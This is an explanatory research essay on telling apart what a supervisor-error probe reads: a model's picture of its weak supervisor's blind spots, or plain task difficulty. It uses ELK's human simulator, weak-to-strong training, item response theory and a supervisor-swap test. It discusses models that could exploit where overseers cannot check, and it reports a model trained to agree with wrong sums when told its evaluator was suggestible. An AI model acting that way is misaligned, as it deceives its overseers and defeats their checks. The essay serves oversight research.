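# Telling a model's representation of its supervisor's competence apart from its representation of task difficulty

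## What a supervisor-error probe may be reading

A supervisor-error probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of an AI model, called the strong student, and predicts whether a weak supervisor will misjudge the model's answer. A weak supervisor is a less capable person or model whose labels or judgements are used to train or check the student. These probes are of interest because AI systems now do work that their overseers cannot fully check, and a system that represented where its overseer makes mistakes could in principle exploit them. A probe that predicts those mistakes may be detecting such a representation, or it may be detecting only that some questions are hard.

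Take an invented case. A strong model answers two thousand chemistry questions and a weaker model marks each answer right or wrong. A reliable answer key shows where the judge's marks are mistaken: it passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones. While the student works, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. The experimenter stores the activations at the end of each answer, notes whether the judge erred, and fits a linear probe to the pairs. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the standard form for a model's own errors, and it carries over directly:

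p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the probe reaches an AUC of 0.85 on fresh questions. If we then draw one misjudged answer and one correctly judged answer at random, the probe has an 85% chance of giving the misjudged one the higher score. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

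The probe is trained only on the student's activations and a record of the judge's errors, so anything in the activations that correlates with those errors will raise the AUC. A high AUC therefore does not by itself show that the student represents what its judge cannot do.

### Five candidates

The probe may be reading the judge's own limits, which is the possibility that makes it interesting. Suppose this judge ignores the labels (R) and (S), which distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. One item asks what forms when hydroxide displaces the bromine in (R)-2-bromobutane in a single step. This reaction inverts the arrangement of groups around the carbon, so the answer is (S)-2-butanol. The student writes (R)-2-butanol and the judge passes it, although other judges with the same overall accuracy catch the error. The judge has a blind spot, a kind of item on which it errs much more often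 than its overall accuracy suggests.

General hardness would produce the same kind of record. Most solvers and most checkers, including this judge, will get some step wrong on an item that asks for the product of a twelve-step synthesis. The student's own uncertainty would also produce this kind of record. When asked for the boiling point of an obscure ester, the student gives a different figure each time, and the judge accepts any of them because it has no figure to compare them with.

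A less obvious possibility is that the question is ambiguous. "What is the oxidation state of sulfur in thiosulfate?" has the answer +2 if one averages over the two sulfur atoms, but the atoms sit in different positions and many chemists assign them different values. A judge that accepts only one convention will mark a defensible answer wrong. Finally, the topic may be rare. A question about the most stable oxidation state of protactinium is simple, but few texts discuss the element, so both student and judge have had little chance to learn about it.

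At least two of these alternatives have been found in the activations of current models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports linear probes that predict how difficult a task is for people and how likely the model is to succeed at it, both from activations recorded before the model writes anything.

The difficulty signal in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* appears to be linear, since a nonlinear probe did about as well as a linear one. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe for a model's own errors on 100 mathematics problems. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on 200 other problems with one small model, though other models' results went as low as about 0.7. They also had models attempt the same problem several times, and the probe scored wrong attempts higher on average than right ones. The probe's signal therefore reflects more than the question's difficulty, at least in most of the models they tried.

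A supervisor-error probe could score well by using either signal. Work on models that draw boxes around the objects a text names gives some indication of how much of an error probe's success may come from this. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection* (2026) includes a test of whether a detector can identify which model erred on a given item, which holds the item's difficulty fixed. A supervised linear probe picked the right model in 54.0% of 510 cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe was trained on a different dataset, so poor transfer may explain part of the weak result, and another detector reached 61.7%.

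### Where the worry comes from

The distinction between tracking the world and tracking one's judge goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for them to label with confidence.

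Two different reporters fit those labels. The direct translator answers honestly, by translating what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The two give the same answers on the training scenarios, so training does not favor the direct translator. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

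*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this in two theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every agent that performs optimally on the training objective under all changes of circumstance is an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator is perfect in training but errs somewhere outside it, a training method that does not favour any optimal agent over another may still produce an evaluation simulator. The second theorem does not establish how likely this is. Both theorems concern idealised agents, and real students fall well short of optimal. The impossibility result covers training that depends only on behaviour, which is one reason to look at activations.

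Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe entries with a proposal that closely resembles a supervisor-error probe. They would expose a human simulator by checking whether the simulator's activations help a second model predict human behaviour. The check must distinguish predicting people from answering well, for instance by testing predictions of people's answers where they are unsure. The organisers' counterexample is a simulator whose workings are so scrambled that no second model can use them. In that case, failing to find a model of the judge would be weak evidence that none exists.

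The experimental counterpart is weak-to-strong training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They then fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to obtain a ceiling, and measured

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

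A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor. With GPT-4 as student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the value on language tasks was typically about one half. The student had used knowledge that its supervisor lacked, but it is unclear how much of the remaining shortfall came from imitating the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues caution that present models may have no ready-made features for a small model's errors, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour well, an issue they call imitation saliency. A null result with a small model as judge may therefore not carry over to human judges.

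Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, describes two classifiers that give the same outputs on a set of statements that people can label reliably. One sorts statements by whether they are true, the other by whether smart humans think they are true. The problem is to tell from their internals which is which. The natural method is to break the activations into features that a person can name, keep the ones that affect the output, and see which inputs activate them. Marks and his coauthors had used this method successfully on a small classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had mostly learned gender, and in that case the gender features were easy to spot.

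Marks expects the naming step to fail for truth. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" respond to the same statements wherever people judge correctly, so the features are as hard to tell apart as the classifiers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a similar limitation, that its probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted belief and fact. Features for "this judge will miss it" and "this is hard" present the same problem. Marks is more hopeful about cases where the bad classifier must rely on something conspicuous, such as the state of a camera. A feature that responded to who the judge is, with the question unchanged, would be similarly conspicuous.

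The answer matters because the two readings require different responses. The chemistry student might give sound answers where its judge can check them and poor ones elsewhere. If it gives poor answers because those items are hard, more training or a more capable student should help, and a different judge of the same answers would not change its behaviour. If it is tracking what the judge can check, a more capable student may make the problem worse, and good behaviour under one judge is weak evidence of good behaviour under another.

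Models can learn to respond to a description of their evaluator. Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) trained a model to check simple sums under a reward that partly favoured agreement with a user's wrong answer, and told it in each prompt how suggestible the evaluator was. When they then described a strict evaluator, the model endorsed wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The effect was strong in six of nine training runs and absent in the other three. Because the prompts stated the evaluator's weakness outright, the experiment leaves open the harder question of whether a student infers such a weakness from experience.

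### Decodable, about the supervisor, and used

An AUC of 0.85 supports the claim that information predicting the judge's errors can be decoded from the student's activations. Even this claim needs a check, because a probe with many weights can fit noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends training the same kind of probe on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy.

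That the information is about the supervisor is a separate claim, and a higher AUC does not establish it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that applies here with a change of labels. Let T be 1 if the judge errs and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the item is hard in general and 0 otherwise. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

s₂ gives every misjudged item a score of at least 1 and every correctly judged item a score of at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore rank every misjudged item above every correctly judged one, so both have an AUC of 1. But s₂ changes whenever hardness does, even if the judge's verdict stays equally good.

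Klein found that real probes behave like this. In one experiment, probes were trained to read a restaurant review's opinion of the service, using data in which the opinion of the food agreed with it 90% of the time. For probes statistically equivalent to the best one, changing only a review's opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good-service and bad-service reviews (in one of the two models tested). Training on data without the correlation reduced the shift considerably. A similar correlation is built into a judge's errors, because judges err more on hard items. With only one judge, the data contain no cases where that judge's limits vary while the item stays the same.

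A probe can also predict the judge's errors when the student does not represent the judge. Suppose the student represents only that a question concerns mirror-image molecules. A probe trained on the judge's record will put a large weight on that feature and predict the judge's errors on that topic very well. But the link between topic and judge is then in the probe's weights, which learned it from the experimenter's labels. Barez and colleagues distinguish more generally between a property that one can compute from a representation and one that the representation encodes. In a simpler example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may mostly detect which word is present, and get the category right because particular words belong to particular categories.

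The last claim is that the student causally uses the information, so that changing it inside the model changes behaviour in the predicted way. One test deletes the direction w that the probe found:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the model continue from h′. Another, activation patching, copies the relevant part of the activations from one input into the run on another. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied both kinds of test to tiny models that learn to close nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, but deleting the depth direction had almost no effect on performance. Blocking the model's attention to the one bracket that needed closing cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points, against about 1 point for a randomly chosen link.

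However, if deleting a direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the directions they deleted help steer attention. Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching middle-layer activations flipped the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

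Yuan and colleagues call their error signal "diagnostic, not causal" after four attempts to use it to improve a model's reasoning failed. This reading seems too strong. An error signal might well influence how a model hedges or when it stops, even if changing the signal doesn't make the mathematics more accurate. Some of the patching also wrecked the output altogether, so it provides little evidence about the signal's normal role. In the chemistry student's case, if the direction represents the judge's limits and the student uses that information, shifting it towards "this judge will miss it" should change how the student answers that judge, for example by making the student more willing to submit a guess, without changing its ability to solve the problem.

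## Why the errors of one supervisor cannot settle the question

People who design school tests have long faced a similar problem. When a pupil gets a question wrong, the pupil may be weak or the question may be hard, and the wrong answer alone doesn't distinguish the two. Item response theory is the family of statistical models that test designers use to separate them. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and places both on one scale. If we put a weak supervisor in the pupil's place, its simplest version (the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch) becomes

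P(supervisor j errs on item i) = σ(b_i − a_j)

Here b_i is the difficulty of checking item i, a_j is the ability of supervisor j, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function also used in the probe's formula. Difficulty and ability are measured in logits, the natural logarithms of odds. A supervisor errs half the time on items whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% of the time on items one logit harder, 88% on items two logits harder and 12% on items two logits easier.

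If one supervisor, A, judges every item, A's ability a_A is constant, and A's chance of erring varies only with the item's difficulty b_i. The AUC depends only on how a score ranks the items, so a probe that reads b_i and a probe that reads A's chance of erring will have the same AUC. We also cannot tell from A's record whether A is a poor judge of easy items or a good judge of hard ones, because adding 1 to a_A and to every b_i leaves every probability unchanged.

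With I items and J supervisors, the Rasch model has I + J − 1 free parameters, and the experimenter has I × J verdicts. For 400 items and one supervisor, that is 400 parameters and 400 verdicts. A second supervisor adds 400 verdicts but only one parameter. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes a similar count for an AI judge that rates the same things under several wordings of its prompt, where two wordings are enough to determine the underlying quantity.

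Even when there are enough verdicts to fit the model, there may be too few to measure each item's difficulty well. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 language models grade pupils' short science answers and fitted an extended Rasch model to the results. Estimates of the graders' abilities from two halves of the answers correlated at above 0.99. The correlation was only about 0.79 when they split the graders in half and estimated each answer's difficulty from eight or nine verdicts. An experimenter with two or three supervisors will measure difficulty much less precisely, so their attempt to control for it will leave much of it uncontrolled.

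### Nested and crossed blind spots

Adding supervisors does not help much if each is simply better than the last. Suppose a first-year student, a graduate and a professor mark the same chemistry answers, and each errs on exactly the items whose difficulty exceeds their ability. The professor's errors are then a subset of the graduate's, which are a subset of the first-year's.

Knowing how many of the three judges missed each item is enough to reproduce this whole record. The first-year errs when the count is at least one, the graduate when it is at least two, and the professor when it is three. A count like this reproduces any nested record, whatever produced it. Even if the professor's advantage over the graduate comes from questions about mirror-image molecules, and the graduate's advantage over the first-year comes from arithmetic, the record still fits one scale. If a student represented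 only the count, we could build a good supervisor-error probe for each of the three judges, and all three probes could use the same direction in the activations, with different constants.

Judges A and B have crossed blind spots when each fails on some items where the other succeeds. A single scale of difficulty and ability cannot produce this pattern if judges err only on items too hard for them. An item that A misses and B catches would mean B is more able, while an item that B misses and A catches would mean the opposite. Real judges also err by chance, so one such pair of items is weak evidence, and the pattern has to hold across many items of the same kind.

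To describe crossed blind spots, the model needs a term for how a given supervisor does on a given type of item:

P(supervisor j errs on item i) = σ(b_i − a_j + c_t(i),j)

Here t(i) is the type of item i, and c is how much worse supervisor j does on that type than its ability and the items' difficulty would predict. A large positive c means that supervisor j has a blind spot for that type.

The grading model that Cong and colleagues fitted has a term like this. It treats each question the pupils answered as a type and gives each grader an adjustment for it. The adjustments for a question must average zero across graders, because otherwise a shift in all of them could be offset by a change in the difficulty of the answers to that question. With only one grader, this rule would force every adjustment to be zero. Without the rule, we could raise the difficulty of every chemistry item by 1 and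 lower A's chemistry adjustment by 1, and the model would fit the record equally well. A second supervisor's verdicts on the same items prevent this, and if its blind spots are on different types of item from A's, the adjustments are large enough to distinguish from noise. The estimates may still be too small, because Cong and colleagues penalised large adjustments five times as heavily as large abilities or difficulties. Their check on simulated data covered abilities and difficulties but not the adjustments.

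Real judges show something like a crossed pattern. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 language models on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Each judge scored each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted a form of the Rasch model that allows for strict and lenient raters, and measured how far the actual ratings fell from the predicted ones. They counted a rating task as hard for a group if this gap was above the group's median. Consistency was hard for the models in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%, while coherence was hard for the models in 34.8% and for people in 57.3%. The two groups agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but much less about which tasks were hard (0.15). Because these ratings have no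 answer key, the measure reflects scatter among judges, so it shows where each group is unreliable and not strictly where it is wrong.

### Earlier models of skill and difficulty

Researchers who pay many people to label data want to know which labellers to trust, often without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave the classic solution for medical records. The method starts with a guess at each true answer, estimates each observer's error rates against those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates settle. It produces a table for each observer of how often they give each answer for each true answer, which can show, for instance, that one observer passes many wrong answers but rarely fails a right one. But the model treats all items with the same true answer as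 equally hard.

Thirty years later, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each item. In their model

P(labeller i is right about image j) = σ(α_i β_j)

where α_i is the labeller's skill and β_j is the easiness of the image. As β_j approaches zero, even the best labeller is reduced to guessing. A negative α_i describes someone who can tell the categories apart but reverses the labels. In a simulation with easy and hard images, this model got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid and Skene method and 11.2% for a majority vote. On 160 photographs of smiles that paid labellers sorted into spontaneous and social ones, it agreed with certified experts 78% of the time and majority vote did so 72% of the time. Whitehill and colleagues describe the model as a version of item response theory for cases where the right answers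 are unknown. It still has only one scale of skill and one of difficulty, so it has no room for crossed blind spots.

Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, removed that restriction in 2010. They describe each image by a list of attributes, x_i, and each labeller by a list of weights on those attributes, w_j, together with a threshold τ_j:

P(labeller j answers yes to image i) = Φ(w_j · x_i − τ_j)

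where Φ is another S-shaped curve. In one test they created crossed blind spots on purpose. The images showed invented creatures called greebles, of two classes that differed in both height and colour, with some overlap in each. The researchers told some labellers to go by height and others to go by colour. From the labels alone, the model recovered two dimensions and two groups of labellers, which matched the instructions. Some images were hard for the height group and easy for the colour group, and others were the reverse. Some were hard for everyone.

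A second test used photographs of waterbirds, and nobody told the labellers what to look for. When asked whether a picture contained a duck, they fell into roughly three groups. One group accepted only ducks, another also accepted grebes, and the third accepted grebes and geese as well. The multidimensional model got 75.4% of the labels right, majority vote 68.3%, and the model with a single difficulty for each image 60.4%. The single scale may not be the only reason the last model did worse than voting, since that model also has no term for labellers who are too ready to answer yes. Welinder and colleagues found in simulations that leaving out this term can make the model less accurate than majority vote.

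The formula with w_j · x_i has nearly the same form as a linear probe. The image's attributes, x_i, might include the length of a bird's neck, and none of them concerns the labellers. Everything specific to labeller j is in the weights w_j and the threshold. A supervisor-error probe for A predicts errors (labels that differ from the truth) rather than labels, but anything specific to A is likewise in its weights.

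### Comparing groups at equal ability

In educational testing, the counterpart of the item-type term is called differential item functioning. A test question functions differently for two groups if members of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. A difference in the groups' average scores isn't enough, because one group may simply know more. Analysts therefore match people first, usually on total score, and then compare the groups within each level. One common method fits

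log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ · score + β₂ · group + β₃ · (score × group)

If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the question favours one group by the same amount at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability and may reverse.

The effect can be large for language models too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English items from a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark with the same items in other languages, after allowing for overall differences. On average, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the general knowledge items had a significantly different difficulty outside English. For these items, the average change was equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the chance of a right answer. Bad translations of particular items may account for some of this, but the same question still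 did not have a single difficulty across languages.

A student can also learn such group differences without representing either group. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict differential item functioning from the text of 42,180 school test questions. Many of the words the predictions relied on reflected minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. A question's wording indicates its topic, so if two groups differ in how well they know that topic, the wording predicts which group will do worse.

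Krishnan and Savelka (2026) find a similar structure among pupils. In *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, they sorted pupils into five classes by which mathematics questions each pupil answered correctly. The paper describes one class as able to explain why dividing by a fraction makes a number larger but unable to work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4. A language model wrote these descriptions from each class's five strongest and five weakest questions, so the details are less secure than the finding that the classes differ. Krishnan and Savelka conclude that difficulty arises from the question and the population of learners together.

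### Chemistry and law

An invented example shows how much we can learn from two supervisors with different blind spots. Supervisor A is weak at chemistry and supervisor B is weak at law. The example has four cells, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, with 100 items in each. At each difficulty level, B's error rate in law equals A's in chemistry, and B's in chemistry equals A's in law. The last two columns of the table assume that A's and B's errors are independent within each cell. For easy chemistry, A errs on 30% of items and B on 5%, so A errs and B does not on an average of 100 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5 items.

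| Items | A errs | B errs | Only A errs | Only B errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chemistry | 30 | 5 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| Hard chemistry | 70 | 20 | 56 | 6 |
| Easy law | 5 | 30 | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| Hard law | 20 | 70 | 6 | 56 |
| Total | 125 | 125 | 94 | 94 |

Take first a score that reads only whether an item is easy or hard. For any score with two values, counting ties as half,

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of errors with the high value − share of correct cases with the high value)

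A makes 125 errors, 90 of them (72%) on hard items, and gives 275 correct verdicts, 110 of them (40%) on hard items. The AUC is therefore ½ + ½ × (0.72 − 0.40) = 0.66. An experimenter with only A's record might take this as modest evidence that the student represents A's limits, although the score contains nothing about A.

The disagreement subset contains the items that exactly one of the two supervisors gets wrong, about 188 here. The task is now to rank the items that A got wrong above those that B got wrong. Each supervisor errs on 94 of these items, 62 of them hard, so the easy-or-hard score has an AUC of 0.50.

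In the Rasch model this result holds in general. If two supervisors disagree about an item and their errors are otherwise independent, the odds that A is the one who erred are

odds = e^(b_i − a_A) / e^(b_i − a_B) = e^(a_B − a_A)

The difficulty b_i has cancelled. Whether the item is easy or hard, it gives no indication of which supervisor got it wrong.

This cancellation requires both supervisors' accuracy to fall at the same rate as items get harder. In Whitehill and colleagues' model, the odds become e^((α_B − α_A)β_i), so difficulty helps predict who erred unless the two supervisors have equal skill. Real graders may well break this assumption, since Cong and colleagues found that language models with similar overall scores differed substantially in how quickly their grading got worse on harder answers. A single difficulty scale could therefore still produce an AUC slightly above 0.50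 on the disagreement subset. The supervisors in the example avoid this problem because their error rates match each other's on both easy items (17.5%) and hard ones (45%).

Now suppose a score depends only on whether an item is about chemistry or law. Chemistry accounts for 84.5 of the 94 items on which only A errs (90%) and 9.5 of the 94 on which only B errs (10%), so the AUC is ½ + ½ × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90. The AUC would be 0.80 if A and B shared none of their errors, and 1 if they shared as many as the table allows. This score contains nothing about A either. As with the mirror-image feature, the probe's training labels supply the link between topic and judge.

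The model with the item-type term describes the example well. Chemistry looks harder than law by a little over 2 logits on A's record alone, and easier by the same amount on B's. When we fit both records together, the two subjects come out equally difficult, and each supervisor has an adjustment of about 1.1 logits up for its weak subject and 1.1 down for its strong one. Chemistry looked harder on A's record because of A's weakness in the subject, which we could detect only with B's verdicts. The fit shows that A has a blind spot, but it describes only the supervisors' record, so it doesn't show whether the student represents that blind spot.

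Checking whether the probe transfers from A to B does not help here. A score that uses only topic and difficulty, ranking the four cells by A's error rates, predicts A's errors with an AUC of 0.80. It predicts B's with an AUC of 0.36, which is worse than guessing, although B has the same overall accuracy as A. A probe could therefore work for A and fail for B even if the student had no specific knowledge of A.

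A disagreement subset can therefore rule out a single difficulty scale if the supervisors' error rates are matched at each level, but it cannot rule out topic recognition. Published experiments that test probes on such subsets have the same limit. Balancing the topics would remove this explanation, and the experimenter could then balance question length, or whether the answer contains a number, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the news summary experiment, Cong and colleagues used surface properties such as wording, article length and the number of digits to partly predict which rating tasks were easy for people and hard for language models, with an AUC of 0.63 overall and 0.72 for relevance.

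### "Difficulty for A"

The problem remains however finely the experimenter sorts the items. Collect everything in the model that bears on A's errors into one quantity:

d_A(i) = b_i − a_A + c_t(i),A

Let d_A(i) be the difficulty of item i for supervisor A. If A is the student's only judge, d_A depends only on the item, as word count does. A probe that reads a model of A and a probe that reads d_A as a fixed property of items would match on every item, so no statistic computed from their outputs can tell them apart. A separate probe for a second supervisor, B, on the same activations only adds a second property of items, d_B.

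If A judged the student during training, a probe direction that matches a very peculiar blind spot of A's is reasonable evidence that A's errors left a trace. Suppose A gets mirror-image labels wrong, but only in questions about bromine, and a simple probe finds a direction that matches this pattern exactly after a few training examples. The student seems unlikely to have such a direction unless it had learned about A. But if A had no part in the training and is not mentioned in the input, the student could not have learned about A in particular, so the match must come from features of the items or from errors that A shares with other judges.

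Even a trace of A's errors in the student could have two explanations. The student may have learned that wrong answers get through on bromine questions with mirror-image labels, regardless of the supervisor, or it may have learned that A lets them through. If it learned the first, it would go on treating those questions as unchecked after B takes over, although B checks them well. If it learned the second, it would stop, provided it could tell that B was now the judge.

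Evidence of a model of the supervisor therefore needs a supervisor swap, in which the item stays the same and the judge changes. Let s(i, j) be the probe's score, in logits, when the student works on item i and supervisor j will judge the answer. If the score follows the supervisors' actual chances of erring, then

s(i, A) − s(i, B) = (a_B − a_A) + c_t(i),A − c_t(i),B

The difficulty b_i cancels again, as does anything else about the item that does not depend on the judge. In the chemistry and law example, a_A equals a_B, so naming A instead of B should raise the score by a little over 2 logits on chemistry items and lower it by the same amount on law items. The score from a probe that tracks topic, or d_A as a fixed property, would not change on either kind of item.

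The reversal between subjects matters more than the size of the change. A student might represent only that the prompt names A, and a linear probe could give that feature some weight, which would shift the score by the same amount on every item. A student that represented A as a worse judge in general would produce the same uniform shift, and that shift is enough to represent any difference between two supervisors on a single Rasch scale. Only a change that goes up for chemistry and down for law requires the activations to combine the supervisor's identity with the item's subject.

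The experimenter can also swap the supervisors during training, by having A train one copy of the student and B another, and then giving both copies the same items. This suits cases where the student's only information about a supervisor comes from that supervisor's verdicts, but the comparison is less direct because the two copies may store the same information in different directions. A probe fitted to one copy may then fail on the other for reasons unrelated to the supervisors.

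## Difficulty for people, for models and for checkers

Supervisor swaps take a lot of work, so it is worth first finding out how well difficulty alone could predict a supervisor's errors. In mathematics it could probably predict them quite well, because linear probes are good at ranking problems by how hard people find them.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested 60 open-weight language models on problems that have difficulty scores based on item response theory. The scores come from people's answers for the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are contests for secondary school students, and from language models' answers for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For 500 problems from each set, Lugoloobi and Russell recorded each model's activations after it had read the problem but before it wrote anything. They then fitted linear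 probes at every layer to predict the difficulty scores. They measured how well the probes ordered new problems by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the right one. The best probe reached about 0.88 on the AMC problems and 0.58 on GSM8K.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models. However, the two correlations they compare come from different problems as well as different kinds of label. GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, and a narrow range of difficulty lowers the correlation even if the probe is equally good.

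Model size made little difference on the AMC problems. All the models scored between 0.82 and 0.88, and a coding model with half a billion parameters, which presumably can solve few of these problems, scored 0.84. A student could therefore carry good information about which problems people find hard without being able to solve them.

### Both kinds of label on the same problems

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* avoids confounding the kind of label with the choice of problems by labelling the same AMC problems with both their difficulty for people and the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. The researchers trained probes on 640 problems and tested them on 2,975 others. They also trained a baseline using only how often each word appeared in the problem, with more weight on rarer words (TF-IDF). The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and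 GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three settings for how much it reasons.

| Predicted quantity and method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for people, word counts | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
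| Model's own success, word counts | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Difficulty for people is easier to read from a model's activations than the model's own success rate, even on the same problems. The gap widens as GPT-OSS reasons more, but some of the widening may come from the labels. Each GPT-OSS success rate comes from only five attempts, so it can take just six values. The model's accuracy on these problems also rose from 60% at low effort to 84% at high effort, which left fewer failures to predict. On MATH, another benchmark, probes that predicted whether the model's most common answer would be right had an AUC of about 0.85 at all three effort levels, so more reasoning does not always make a model's errors harder to predict.

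The word-count baseline matters a great deal for any claim about internal representation. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in rank that a method accounts for. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe accounts for about 76% of the variation in difficulty for people, and word counts alone account for about 52%, roughly two thirds as much. The activations contain information about the words the model has just read, so a probe could reach a rank correlation of 0.72 by detecting words that tend to appear in hard problems, even if the model represented nothing about difficulty.

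The remaining third is better evidence, but it could still reflect word order or the problem's structure, which word counts ignore. A stricter baseline would use a different model's activations on the same text. Word counts can also predict errors. On MATH, they predicted GPT-OSS's failures with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, so a supervisor-error probe with a similar AUC might detect little more than vocabulary.

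### Whether models use the difficulty signal

Lugoloobi and Russell also tested whether the difficulty direction affects behaviour. They added multiples of the weights of a probe for human difficulty to the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as it solved problems. Pushing the activations towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty. Pushing them towards "hard" mostly lowered it, although a small push helped on hard problems.

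This steering result shows that the direction affects the output, but it is weak evidence that the model uses an estimate of difficulty. In the paper's example, the unsteered model repeated one word until it reached the length limit, and steering towards "easy" stopped this. Steering towards "easy" also generally made answers shorter and led the model to write more Python code. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from a change in format. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with random directions and tested steering on only one small model.

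Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on mathematics problems with difficulty labels from 3 to 9. They used it to find attention heads in the last layer that responded differently to easy and hard problems. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. By strengthening some heads and weakening others, they could raise the probe's estimate for level 5 problems from 5.0 to 6.3 or lower it to 3.2.

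That result is close to circular, because Lee and colleagues used the same probe to choose the heads and to measure the effect. When they used a separately trained probe on new problems, the results were mixed. In a Qwen model, intervening to lower the difficulty estimate moved it by 0.14 with the chosen heads and by 0.37 with random ones. In a DeepSeek model, it moved by 0.65 with the chosen heads and by 0.07 with random ones. The interventions also changed how much the models wrote, but not in a consistent direction. Difficulty is easy to decode in these models, but it is still unclear whether they causally use it.

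### More than one kind of difficulty

So far difficulty has been a single number for each problem, but one number may be too few. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave language models 1,040 planning questions of eight types. Some ask about a single move, such as which step of a plan is the first that cannot be carried out. Others require a search through everything that could ever happen, such as naming an action that can never become possible. The researchers fitted several item response models to the answers, and the one they preferred was

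P(model i solves item j) = σ(θ_i1 − b_j1) × σ(θ_i2 − b_j2)

Here θ_i1 and θ_i2 are the model's two abilities, and b_j1 and b_j2 are the item's two difficulties. Because the probabilities multiply, a model cannot make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other. Larger models were much better on the first ability, which concerns single moves, but hardly any better on the second, which concerns search.

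Moving from a single scale to two dimensions modestly improved accuracy in predicting held-out answers, from 84.7% to 86.1%. The two-dimensional model also scored better on standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. But a two-dimensional version that let one ability compensate for the other predicted no more accurately than the single scale.

Two difficulties per item would be enough to produce crossed blind spots. Suppose the same formula gives the chance that a supervisor judges an item correctly, and that supervisor A has abilities (2, 0) and supervisor B has (0, 2). On an item with difficulties (1, −1), A judges correctly 53% of the time and B 26%. On an item with difficulties (−1, 1), the figures are reversed. A probe that reads both difficulties could therefore predict which supervisor erred on the disagreement subset, even though the difficulties describe only the items.

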